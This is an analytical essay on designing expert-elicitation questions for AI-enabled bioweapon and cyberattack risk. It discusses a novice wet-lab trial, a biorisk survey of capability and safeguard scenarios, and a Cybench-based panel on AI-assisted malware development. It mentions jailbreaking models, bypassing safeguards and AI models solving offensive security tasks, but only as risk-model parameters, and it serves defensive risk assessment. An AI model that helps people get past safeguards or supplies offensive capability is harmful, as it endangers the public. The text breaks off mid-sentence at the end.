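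**Troubleshooting judgment** is the ability to notice that something has gone wrong, work out why and decide what to change. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told the Hindustan Times that making a virus isn't as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The newspaper adds that nobody can learn to diagnose a failed experiment from a textbook alone. The Virology Capabilities Test measures only part of this ability, because a novice would have to notice the problem first, while the test's questions come with a description, and often a picture, from an expert who knew what to record.

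**Organisational capacity** is the ability to assemble people, equipment and materials and keep them working together, perhaps in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts on the podcast that Libya bought uranium enrichment equipment on the black market, but it stayed in its delivery crates because nobody there could use it.

It matters which of these an expert means, because different people are qualified to judge them:

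| | Who can judge whether a task needs it | Who can judge whether an AI system can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily skill | People who teach beginners at the bench | Specialists in machine vision and laboratory robots, with a bench scientist checking the results |
| Unwritten tricks | Scientists who have done that particular procedure | Machine learning evaluators, using questions and answers from those scientists |
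| Troubleshooting judgment | Bench scientists who know the common faults | Neither field alone, because the advice depends on what the user notices and reports |
| Organisational capacity | Historians of weapons programmes and intelligence analysts | No established group; researchers who study how teams work with AI come closest |

Unwritten tricks come closest to being a separable node. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a test that works roughly as the table suggests. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote some questions that require knowing people in the field and others that require having tried the protocol. Every model tested beat the 63% scored by a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. All the questions were multiple choice, so the test covers only what its writers could put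 into words.

The scientists on the panel also need the relevant expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in the interview that expertise with one biological agent helps little with another, so a panel of "virologists" may include nobody who has done the procedure in the question.

Experts in this dispute often make claims outside their own field. When Hear This Idea's interviewer suggested a machine that looks at a dish and reports whether the cells are healthy, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that it was possible, because she thought a human would always be needed somewhere in the chain. She knows a great deal about why people need that judgment, but whether a camera and a model can provide it is a machine learning question. Olvera thinks AI could give feedback on live video, and even the most skeptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected laboratory robots to eventually make expertise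 easier to transfer. A machine learning researcher who says that steady hands don't matter is also making a claim outside their field.

### Two readings of the same trial

The trial of novices hasn't brought the camps together, because each can point to a different part of it.

For those who think tacit knowledge is the main barrier, the important result is how few participants finished. Olvera notes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the basic workflow in the trial was only a fraction of what a weapon would require. Hong and colleagues also made the work easier than it would be in reality by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying the DNA task and not asking anyone to combine the separate tasks into a single project. Over time, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would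 have helped.

Someone on the other side would first point out that more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells with no teacher and no AI. Active Site itself interprets its results as showing signs that AI modestly helped with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many participants failed to assemble DNA because their plan was wrong, which better advice in writing could have fixed.

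The cell result counts against the strong claim that novices can't learn hands-on work without a mentor. It is much weaker evidence against the view that some procedures need one, because growing cells is a common technique with many filmed demonstrations online. The DNA result poses a problem for both sides. So many plans were wrong that it can't show poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But Brent and McKelvey had said that models from 2024 could already guide motivated users, and here newer models gave novices bad advice on a simplified task. One possible explanation is that Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer. Neither result is much evidence about organisational capacity, since everyone worked alone in a laboratory that somebody else had built.

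The low completion rate also leads to an argument about long chains. Olvera calculates that if an attack has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole chain succeeds less than 1% of the time. That is correct if the attacker gets one try at each step. If they can try each step three times, and the tries are independent, each step's chance rises to 87.5% and the chain's to about 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who lacks a skill will tend to fail for the same reason each time, so the true figure should lie somewhere between. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much time the attacker has to retry, even if the assumed difficulty of each step stays the same.

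### Questions that can be scored

"Does tacit knowledge matter?" is a bad question to put to a panel, because the answers don't reveal what success rates the experts expect. Suppose two experts both expect 15 out of 100 novices to succeed at some task. One might say that tacit knowledge matters a lot because 85 people fail, while the other says it's no protection because 15 succeed. They seem to disagree, but a risk model would use the same number for both. Two experts could also agree that tacit knowledge matters while one expects a 1% success rate and the other expects 30%.

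The same person can also give different answers depending on how the question is put. On the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said of course they could. She then asked him to describe each stage of the work, and at each one he thought of something else they would have to know. By the end he had decided it wasn't so simple, and American scientists changed their minds in the same way. The second answer isn't necessarily better, because she had her own view and was asking the questions, and a long list of obstacles will make almost anything sound harder. But a panel that was asked only the general question would have recorded the first answer.

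There is more agreement about what to measure than about the conclusion. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks based on the tasks that a project requires. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants data from watching scientists use AI tools in real experiments, and on the podcast she complains that people discuss each new technology as if it helped either completely or not at all, when they should ask whether it helps by half a percent or ten. David Manheim, who works on AI and biological risk, told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing". A question that takes this seriously would read something like this:

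*Out of 100 people with this background, working for this long in an equipped laboratory with this form of help, how many will complete this harmless task to this standard?*

Parry and colleagues put questions of this general kind to the three groups that forecast the trial. Each blank in the question corresponds to something the two camps disagree about.

The panel should estimate each task separately as well as the whole sequence. Each task needs a standard that someone can check without knowing what help the novice had. Including a common procedure and an obscure one would show whether novices succeed mainly where online demonstrations exist.

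Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that people generally need between several months and a year of working side by side to pick up skills that nobody can put into words. An eight-week trial therefore can't distinguish a barrier that stops people from one that delays them. Asking experts to estimate success rates after eight weeks, six months and a year would show which kind of barrier they expect. Two experts might give the same eight-week rate but very different one-year rates, and the one-year rate is the one that matters for a patient attacker.

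Moulange told Wiblin that AI helps people with moderate expertise most, since complete novices fail anyway and top experts don't need it. Whether that's right depends partly on how the benefit is measured. Suppose AI doubles everyone's odds of success, meaning the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Someone who starts at 1% rises to about 2%, someone at 50% rises to about 67%, and someone at 95% rises to about 97%. The person in the middle gains the most percentage points, but the novice's chance of success grows by the largest multiple. A panel should estimate success rates both with and without AI, so that the modeller can calculate either measure.

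A trial could compare novices who get written advice, advice on photographs, feedback on live video, or a human teacher at the bench. If novices do much better with video than with text, some of the skill they lacked was visual. Another group could receive a written plan that a biologist had already checked, which would separate failures caused by bad advice from failures in carrying it out.

Each camp can then say in advance which results would count against its view. A trial would count against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view if novices with only written AI advice did nearly as well as novices with a human teacher, on an uncommon procedure and in an unfamiliar laboratory. A trial would count against Brent and McKelvey's view if novices with a checked plan and a current AI model to question did no better than people with only the internet. Jia and colleagues' view would be weakened if novices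 kept failing at foundational tasks even after many months.

If forecasters don't write down their predictions before a study, either side can explain away the result. One side can say that the task was far from building a real weapon, and the other that the model was out of date or the participants weren't motivated. These objections may well be true, so forecasters should have to say, before they see the result, how much each one would change it.

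The answers can then be scored easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster from the first camp expects 10% of novices to succeed with written AI advice and 60% with a teacher, while one from the second expects 45% and 60%. The trial finds 30% and 55%. The squared errors sum to 0.0425 for the first forecaster and 0.025 for the second, so the second did better. But both misjudged the gap between the two conditions, which was 25 percentage points. The first predicted 50 and the second predicted 15. A modeller can learn from these errors even if neither forecaster changes camp.

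Estimating these success rates requires knowledge of both biology and AI systems, so the dispute is a good test of methods for combining the two. A mixed panel, or a biologist paired with a machine learning expert, could estimate the rates directly, and the organisers could compare their scores with those of biologists and machine learning experts working alone.

Organisational capacity is the hardest part to turn into such a question, because nobody can run a trial of covert weapons programmes. A harmless substitute would be to give several teams the documents for an ordinary industrial process that another team had developed. Some teams would get only the documents, some would also get an AI system, and some would also get a visit from the original team. Forecasters could predict how long each group would take to get the process working. The trial would test whether an AI system could have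 replaced the designers who travelled to Kazakhstan, but it would leave out the effects of secrecy, so a modeller would still have to rely on historians for those.

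## A biorisk survey that described AI capabilities to biologists

A biologist who knows how often beginners fail in the laboratory may have no idea what AI systems will be able to do in two years. To get around this, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote thirteen scenarios, each describing something an AI system could do, and asked biologists how likely a disaster would be if the scenario were true.

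The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in July 2025 in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The respondents, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under the scenarios.

Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. Some came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, so they had probably followed AI more closely than most biologists, but the institute recruited them for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity rather than machine learning.

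| What the experts assumed | Median risk for the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers to the capability scenarios. The survey also described two safeguards. In one, AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. In the other, a law requires companies that make genetic material to order to screen their customers and orders. Together, the safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the increase in the median estimate.

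There was probably a lot of disagreement behind these medians. Parry and colleagues report that when the institute asked the 77 forecasters of the wet-laboratory trial a very similar question, the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more. Those two values differ by a factor of 200, which makes a fivefold increase look small. A modeller has more reason to trust the change from baseline to scenario than the level of either estimate, because each respondent's error about the baseline should partly carry over into their answer to the scenario.

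### A condition that came true early

For any capability, the overall risk splits into two parts:

P(epidemic) = P(capability) × P(epidemic | capability) + P(no capability) × P(epidemic | no capability)

A respondent who gives only the overall risk has to estimate everything on the right-hand side, including how fast AI will progress. Given a capability scenario, the respondent estimates only P(epidemic | capability), which is closer to what a biosecurity expert knows. Somebody else can estimate the probability that the capability will exist, or the modeller can wait to see whether it is developed.

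The institute also asked respondents when they expected each capability, and their answers show why the separation was useful. Most experts thought the capabilities would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, and TIME reports that they didn't know a researcher at SecureBio was already running the test on AI models. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team. The institute thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

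So most respondents were wrong by at least five years about something that happened within months. If the institute had asked only for the overall risk, that error would have affected the answers. Suppose a respondent gave the capability a 5% chance of arriving by early 2026, and put the risk at 1.5% if it arrived and 0.24% if it didn't. Their overall estimate would be 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24%, or about 0.3%. Once o3 passed the test, the 0.3% would have been out of date, and it couldn't have been updated without more information. The 1.5% would still have been usable because it didn't depend on the forecast.

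The second survey gives some reason to doubt TIME's conclusion that human-caused pandemics might now be five times more likely than a year earlier. Active Site first approached the institute about its trial in August 2025, so the test result had been public for at least four months when the 77 forecasters answered. Their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, although the earlier experts' answers implied it should have been closer to 1.5%.

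The comparison is imperfect because the second panel had a larger share of superforecasters, and some of its members may not have heard about the test. AI companies had also begun to add safeguards, which the first panel expected to remove much of the extra risk. But people may also revise their estimates less than they say they would. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again, which would be a better check.

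### A test score or a success rate

The test scenario was supposed to spare respondents from judgments that require knowledge of both AI and biology, but they still had to make a difficult one. To estimate the risk of an epidemic from an AI system's score on a written troubleshooting test, a biologist has to decide how much a system with that score would help a real person at a lab bench.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that determining whether AI raises biological risk requires both a sound account of how it could do so and a robust way to test that account. A test score alone doesn't give survey respondents such an account, so each has to supply their own.

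The influenza scenario, in which half of non-experts can make a live virus, should be more dangerous than one in which a model does well on a written test, because it describes what people can do. Yet its median risk estimate was slightly lower, at 1.25% compared with 1.5% for the test scenario. The difference is too small to mean much by itself, but the influenza figure should have been clearly higher. Many respondents seem to have taken a top test score to mean about as much practical help as the influenza scenario stated outright, or else as a sign that AI had become dangerous in other ways.

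The trial suggests that the first of these inferences was wrong. It began about two months after the April result and gave novices the leading models of the time, but far fewer than half of them made a virus.

Parry and colleagues used a better kind of scenario in the second survey. They asked the forecasters to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models but the same design, tasks and number of participants, and gave them several possible results. If 5% of participants succeeded, the median forecast probability of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. It was 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded.

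Asking about several levels of novice success gives the modeller a rough curve relating success to annual risk. Between 5% and 50%, each additional percentage point of novices who succeed adds a little over 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk. If a real trial found that 15% succeeded, the modeller could estimate an annual risk of about 0.5% without asking the panel again.

The curve also shows how a test-score scenario can mislead. Suppose two biologists both accept the curve, and a modeller asks them about a system that matches top virologists on the test. One thinks such a system would get 10% of novices through the tasks, so she answers 0.4%. The other thinks it would get 50% through, so he answers 1.3%. They disagree only about how useful the AI system is, but the threefold gap between their answers looks like a disagreement about epidemics. If the modeller had stated the success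 rate, they would have given the same answer.

Most of the forecasters thought that success in the trial's harmless tasks was closely related to the ability to construct an influenza virus, but less closely related to the risk of an outbreak. Their forecasts changed accordingly when they learned the real result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus by notably more. This is reasonable, since an outbreak also requires an accident or somebody who wants to cause one, and the trial didn't measure how likely either is.

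A disadvantage of stating scenarios as success rates is that checking whether they have come true requires a trial, while researchers can run a written test on a new model soon after its release. The forecasters also didn't expect the 25% scenario soon. After seeing the 2025 result, they gave a median forecast of 11% for the AI group, even for a repeat of the trial in 2030. But the first panel had also thought its test condition was years away, so a modeller shouldn't rely on the 25% scenario being far off.

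A modeller can keep the written test as an early signal by asking separately what share of novices would succeed with a system that had a given score. This question is a cross-domain node, so it should go to people who know both machine learning and biology, or be tested in a trial. The biologists can then estimate the risk at a given success rate, and the modeller can combine the two estimates.

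### What respondents add to a scenario

Even a precise success rate leaves respondents to decide what else would be different. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit GovAI, shows how much this can matter. Righetti considers attacks by individuals or very small groups. He assumes a trial has found that 11% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months with AI, compared with 1% without it. He also assumes that AI helps them produce plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory, and that nobody has added new safeguards.

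In Righetti's model, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. But a large part of the increase comes from changes that the trial result doesn't cover. Righetti reasons that a system able to help graduates would probably also help biologists with doctorates, so he doubles their success rate from 20% to 40%. He raises the rate for people without a science degree from 0.1% to 1%. He also expects more people to try once they know that AI improves their chances, so he doubles the share of graduates and of people without a science degree who make an attempt.

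Multiplying his central values and adding one change at a time shows how large each effect is. The results differ slightly from his because he ran simulations over ranges of values.

| Change to the model | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| The other two groups also become more successful | 0.69% |
| More people also try | 1.14% |

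Two respondents who agreed with every number in the table could still give different estimates. One who answered only the literal question about graduates would say about 0.5%, and one who followed through all the consequences would say about 1.1%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, and they didn't all treat the consequences the same way. One considered raising the number of people who would try but decided this was too speculative. Another wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor". This reviewer was objecting to the scenario, and a respondent who doesn't believe a condition may, without saying so, answer as if it were only half true.

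Righetti's plan condition also shows how hard it is to follow a scenario through a chain of nodes. In his estimate, AI helps with planning but doesn't change the chance that someone who has made a virus carries out an attack without being stopped. The few graduates who would have got through the laboratory stage without AI would have been unusually able, and so good at the next stage too. AI lets many more ordinary people get through, and he assumes that their lower ability roughly cancels the help with planning. One reviewer couldn't work out how to make the second estimate conditional on the first because the two were too intertwined.

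All of these are effects of the AI system, but respondents may also raise their estimates because of what its capability suggests about other technology. If they learn that an AI system has matched top virologists by early 2026, they also learn that AI in general has probably progressed quickly. Systems in 2028 will then be better still, and specialised biological software may be too. The capability is therefore partly a cause of the higher risk and partly a sign of other things that raise it.

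An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose AI progress has a 75% chance of being slow and a 25% chance of being fast. The probability that a model passes the virology test by early 2026 is 10% if progress is slow and 80% if it is fast. Without the tested model, the risk in 2028 is 0.2% in the slow case and 1% in the fast case. The tested model adds 0.2 percentage points in either case.

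- If a model passes, the chance that progress is fast rises from 25% to about 73%. The risk is 0.73 × 1.2% + 0.27 × 0.4%, or about 0.98%.
- If no model passes, the chance that progress is fast falls to about 7%. The risk is 0.07 × 1% + 0.93 × 0.2%, or about 0.26%.

A consistent respondent would therefore say that the risk is 0.72 percentage points higher if a model passes. The model itself causes 0.2 of those 0.72 points, and the other 0.52 come from what its success shows about AI in general.

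The modeller has to decide which of these numbers to ask for. Someone who wants to know the total risk after a model has passed the test should use the 0.98%, because wider progress also affects that risk. A company deciding whether to release that one model needs the 0.2 points, because holding it back wouldn't slow the rest of the field. If the scenario doesn't make clear which number is wanted, some respondents will give one and some the other, and the median won't be an estimate of either.

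Safeguard scenarios have the same problem. A government might require DNA companies to screen orders because somebody had just attempted an attack, and learning about the law would then be a reason to raise the estimate. The experts' median estimate fell a long way when they assumed the safeguards were in place, so they probably thought mainly of what the safeguards would prevent.

Respondents to the first survey also had to do some of the forecasting that the scenarios were supposed to remove, because the dates didn't match. The institute's capability scenarios had AI reaching certain results in the first quarter of 2026, but the epidemic was to happen in 2028. Respondents had to guess what would happen to AI in between, and the panel's guesses about AI were poor. A scenario that describes the AI systems of 2028 would require less guessing.

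### Rewriting a vague scenario

A modeller in a hurry might write something like this:

*Suppose that AI can give non-experts expert-level help with virology.*

It isn't clear who the non-experts are. In Righetti's model, 0.1% of people with no science degree could make a virus in a laboratory without AI, compared with 1% of science and engineering graduates. So a respondent who pictures an engineer will start from a success rate ten times as high as a respondent who pictures a random adult.

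The description also omits who has access to the system. It might be available only inside the company that built it, available to anyone who pays, or downloadable by people who could then remove its restrictions. Safeguards are a separate matter, because a system may be able to help but refuse to. In the first survey, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when the experts assumed safeguards, so respondents who make different assumptions about them could easily differ by a factor of three.

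The scenario gives no time limit, and the word "can" leaves unclear how reliable the help is. The scenario could describe a system that gives good advice once in twenty conversations or one that is almost never wrong. A success rate among users accounts for reliability, because advice that misleads people will lower the rate.

A better version describes a result from people and states the rest:

*Assume that all of the following is true throughout 2028, even if you think it unlikely. Anyone can use the most capable AI system for $20 a month, and no system that people can download is as good. Researchers have repeated the 2025 laboratory trial with this system, using the same kind of novices, the same eight weeks and the same harmless tasks, and with the system's safeguards switched off. Of every 100 novices, 25 completed the three core tasks with AI and 7 with only the internet. A second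 trial gave almost the same result. The public version has its safeguards on, and one in ten people who want dangerous laboratory help from it find a way past them within three months. Apart from anything that follows from these facts, the world in 2028, including AI's abilities in other fields, is as you expected before reading this.*

The figure of 7 is close to what the 2025 trial measured. The trial result and the strength of the safeguards appear separately because novices doing harmless work are unlikely to trigger the safeguards, so their success is almost no evidence of how well the safeguards would stop an attacker.

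The last sentence limits the estimate to the effect of the capability alone. Respondents can include consequences, such as more people trying, but are not meant to treat the scenario as news about AI in general. A modeller who wants the total risk should instead tell respondents to consider everything the scenario suggests about the state of AI. Asking respondents how many more people they expect to try would also help, since Righetti's figures show how much that assumption can add.

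The modeller can then ask the same question with 10 and 50 novices succeeding instead of 25, without changing any other words. The answers would form a curve like the one from the second survey. Another version could change only the access, so that anyone can download the system. The difference between the answers would show how much the panel thinks access matters.

Scenarios this long take time to answer, and thirteen of them would exhaust most panels. Righetti advised his reviewers to spend about five hours on a baseline and two scenarios, and one reviewer still complained of losing track of what they thought. He had also given the reviewers a draft with his own estimates and reasoning, which showed them exactly what he had in mind but may have pulled their numbers towards his. Respondents to the institute's first survey hadn't seen his estimates, so they avoided that influence but had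 less detail to work with.

A modeller can avoid anchoring the biologists by describing the AI system fully but leaving out any estimate of the risk. Before sending the scenario to the whole panel, it's worth asking two or three biologists to say in their own words who the user is, what the system will refuse to do and how much time the user has. If their answers differ, the scenario needs clarifying.

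## The Cybench pilot and its panel of experts in both AI and security

The biologists in the biorisk survey worked from descriptions of AI systems because AI wasn't their field. At least some cybersecurity experts already work with AI, so they need less explained to them. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, recruited a small panel of these experts for a 2025 pilot, which Malcolm Murray, Henry Papadatos and three colleagues describe in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

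The panel estimated a single node, the probability that a cybercrime group succeeds in developing and deploying malware in a large American company's systems once it has used a targeted email to get in.

### A ladder of tasks

The organisers used a benchmark called *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) to describe how capable the group's AI model was. It consists of 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, where teams find and exploit weaknesses in a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Each task has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

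The times rank the tasks roughly by difficulty, so a modeller can describe a hypothetical AI model by the hardest task it can solve. When Zhang, Perry and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, none solved a task with a time above 11 minutes without hints. By that December, American and British government testers had found five models that reliably solved most tasks with times up to 32 minutes but rarely solved any above that.

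For the pilot, the organisers chose five tasks relevant to attackers, with solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they asked the panel how likely the group would be to create malware with an AI model if that task was the hardest the model could solve. In another study, professional forecasters had put the probability without AI at 25%, and the organisers gave everyone that figure.

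Panellists also had to assume that the group could use the model, either by bypassing its restrictions or by having its weights, the files needed to run it. Their estimates therefore leave out the chance of getting access, and groups without access keep the baseline 25% chance of success. If half of all groups have access and those groups succeed 60% of the time, the overall probability of success is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 25%, or 42.5%.

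The two-hour workshop took place online. The organisers split the panel into two groups and separated people from the same organisation. Experts had 15 minutes for each task under the IDEA protocol: seven and a half to read about it and write down a private estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise their estimates.

### Two groups, two answers

This table gives the averages of the final answers, calculated from the individual estimates in the pilot's appendix.

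| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a malicious script | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% | 25.5%, 30% |
| Exploiting a memory error | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% | 27%, 45% |
| Getting past a filter on Python commands | 2 h 3 min | 39% | 30% | 35% | 30%, 45% |
| Escaping a restricted Python environment | 4 h 4 min | 58% | 33% | 48% | 33%, 60% |
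| Getting past a web application firewall | 5 h 30 min | 72% | 38% | 58% | 38%, 75% |

Both groups thought a model limited to the easiest task would hardly help. For the hardest task, Group A's average estimate was almost three times the baseline and Group B's was about one and a half times. Using either estimate would raise a risk model's predicted damage by the same factor.

The pilot's headline estimate for a model that can solve all of Cybench is 40% to 65%, but nobody's final answer for the top task was in that range. The three people left in Group A said 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two left in Group B both said 38%.

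Group A thought that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, while developing real malware means handling many connected problems at once. Group B also thought that few people know how to use a language model effectively for this kind of work.

It's hard to tell how much of this gap came from the discussions. Before anyone had discussed the easiest task, six of the seven private estimates were between 25% and 35%, so the groups started close together. The seventh, from someone in Group B, was 75% and fell to 30% after the discussion. From the 42-minute task onwards, even the private first estimates in Group A were almost all higher than those in Group B. One member of Group B wrote at the last task that the discussion had persuaded them to focus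 on whether a challenge resembled a real network rather than on how hard it was. In Group A, someone raised their estimate for the four-hour task from 40% to 55% after talking to colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. By the end, the panel's estimates were closer to two independent opinions than to five.

This makes the overall average sensitive to who happened to stay. If two people had stayed in Group A and three in Group B, each giving their group's average, the figure for the top task would have been about 52% instead of 58%. The pilot's organisers suggest treating Group B's estimates as a conservative lower bound. But the more cautious of two groups can still give estimates that are too high, as the superforecasters did for novices with AI in the wet-laboratory trial.

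The panelists disagreed about how much skill at benchmark tasks helps in a real attack, and there was little data on this in early 2025. All of them were supposed to know both AI and security, so the disagreement wasn't between AI researchers and security specialists.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks the company could run, in each of ten attempts. External testers found that it also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. That attack is closer to the connected problems Group B had in mind, so the result somewhat supports Group A. But the simulated networks lacked many of the defences found in real ones, and the model failed on a simulation of an industrial control environment. The testers were also specialists rather than a cybercrime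 group, so the results don't address Group B's point about users.

### Problems with the ladder

Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the best models. Unless the five tasks Anthropic left out include the pilot's hardest, a current model has already passed the top of the pilot's scale, so a modeller can't use that scale to distinguish it from a better model.

The scale was also weak in the middle. Group A's average estimate was slightly lower for the two-hour task than for the 42-minute one, even counting only the three people who answered both. One of them explained that the longer task was more tedious than creative and was covered by a lot of published material. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) supports this doubt about human solve times, reporting that some AI models did better on Cybench's "hard" tasks than on its "medium" ones.

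The panellists also weren't sure whether "can solve" meant once or consistently. Murray and colleagues later defined it to mean that the model succeeds more than nine times in ten on the stated task and on easier ones, and mostly fails on anything harder. This clarifies the term, but a real model may not fit the definition, because it may solve some harder tasks while failing some easier ones.

Some participants said they had felt pushed to raise their estimate with each new task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Giving each person the tasks in a random order would reduce that pressure, but it would make discussion harder to organise because group members would be working on different tasks. The organisers could instead collect all the private estimates first and have the group discuss them afterwards.

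### From twenty invitations to five

The organisers invited twenty people with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI, and eleven accepted. The workshop required only two hours and paid $200 to anyone who could accept payment. Two of the eleven couldn't attend and two had to leave after the first hour, so seven completed every question. The organisers excluded two of those seven for misreading the question, which left five usable sets of answers for the three hardest tasks.

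Later work ran into the same shortage of experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used human experts for only one of its risk models, partly because there were so few suitable people, and simulated experts with language models for the rest. Sometimes the realistic alternative to even a panel of five is for modellers to supply the numbers themselves. Anterola and colleagues, for example, describe the success probabilities in their cyber model as their own illustrative values, which elicited estimates should eventually replace.

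The strongest claim for experts in both fields comes from a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, reported by Jackson and colleagues in 2026. Participants said that domain experts are scarce, that fewer still understand AI development well enough, and that estimates aren't meaningful without people who have both kinds of expertise. They thought superforecasters might match specialists on some questions but doubted they would on highly technical ones. They also said that experts of any kind struggle when they have no data to calibrate on. Jackson and colleagues think elicitation is used heavily partly to make up for evaluations that don't measure what a risk model needs.

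The participants' claim that such experts are necessary is a considered opinion, but nobody has tested it. They also made a weaker version of the claim when discussing who should build risk models. They observed that domain expertise and an understanding of how AI changes operations aren't always found in the same place, and that this affects how to assemble a team. A team can have both kinds of knowledge even if no single member does. Whether one person needs both depends on how well people can explain what they know to each other.

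Jackson and colleagues expect practical understanding of AI to become more common, which seems likely, since many security professionals now use these systems at work. But daily use of a commercial assistant teaches them little about how a model behaves without its safeguards, or how much better it performs with specialised tools. The group of people who know these things will probably stay small for some time.

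### Where these experts work

Nobody seems to have counted the people with working knowledge of both AI and security, but it is fairly easy to identify where they work. Some are at government evaluation bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. Others work on the misuse teams of AI companies, such as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, or in a few academic groups like the one at Stanford that built Cybench.

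The pilot recruited from much the same professional circles. The nine participants who agreed to be named worked for only six employers: UK AISI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the French research institute Inria, Cisco, the testing company Pattern Labs and a think tank. None of the nine worked for a leading AI developer.

In a community this small, the same people often have several roles. The panellist Pierre-François Gimenez of Inria also co-authored the pilot. Three others later co-authored SaferAI's cyber risk models. Another, Kamile Lukosiute, reviewed the workshop paper and led the study behind the $500 billion baseline for yearly cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues use. Two panellists worked at UK AISI, which had helped to run the test that gave the pilot its figures for current models. None of this is improper, but if a later panel agrees with an earlier one,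 a modeller should check how many people and test results the two share before counting the agreement as confirmation.

Selection may bias the estimates upward. A security specialist who thinks AI is useless to attackers has little reason to spend years learning about it, so people who know both fields may have been more worried than their colleagues before they learned about AI. A modeller could check by asking them and ordinary security specialists to estimate something that doesn't involve AI, such as the 25% baseline. If the experts in both fields gave higher answers there too, their knowledge of AI couldn't explain that difference. The pilot doesn't allow this check because everyone received the baseline in advance.

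Many of these experts also have a stake in the answer, though it's not obvious whether this would raise or lower their estimates. A low estimate makes it easier for an AI company to release its model, while a high one makes the work of a misuse team or an evaluation institute look more important. An institute may also want to stay on good terms with developers. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, UK AISI works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, and its leaders include people who previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The workshop's participants wanted a rule that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. A similar rule for panels would bar people from estimating nodes that determine whether their employer's model is released, but they could still brief the panel.

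Restricted information is harder to deal with because it undermines the panel's discussion. UK AISI says that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. A panellist who has seen a model do surprisingly well in an unpublished test could raise their own estimate but couldn't tell the others why. The others would then have to either ignore a well-informed colleague or follow one whose reasons they can't examine.

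Jackson and colleagues report support for tiered disclosure of risk models, in which trusted bodies see more detail than the public. Panels could do something similar by having each expert mark the estimates that depend on restricted information and, where the rules allow, add the number they would have given without it. A small group with the right clearances could discuss the restricted evidence separately. The modeller could then report the results with and without that evidence, and show how much depends on material that outsiders can't check.

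### Checking who knows both fields

The pilot's organisers chose people by reputation, and the comments beside the estimates suggest that the panellists' knowledge was uneven. One called the four-hour task very impressive "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage". Another said they were bad at Java and might have overestimated the last task as a result. Security has many specialisms, and a task outside one's own can look harder than it is. Both panellists were in the group that gave the higher estimates, but two comments are only weak evidence that unfamiliarity raised those estimates.

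Asking experts to rate themselves doesn't solve this, as the nuclear valve study showed. A modeller would learn more from a short test. It might have ten questions on each field, with answers that specialists agree on, and should cover what people learn by doing the work.

A question on AI might be:

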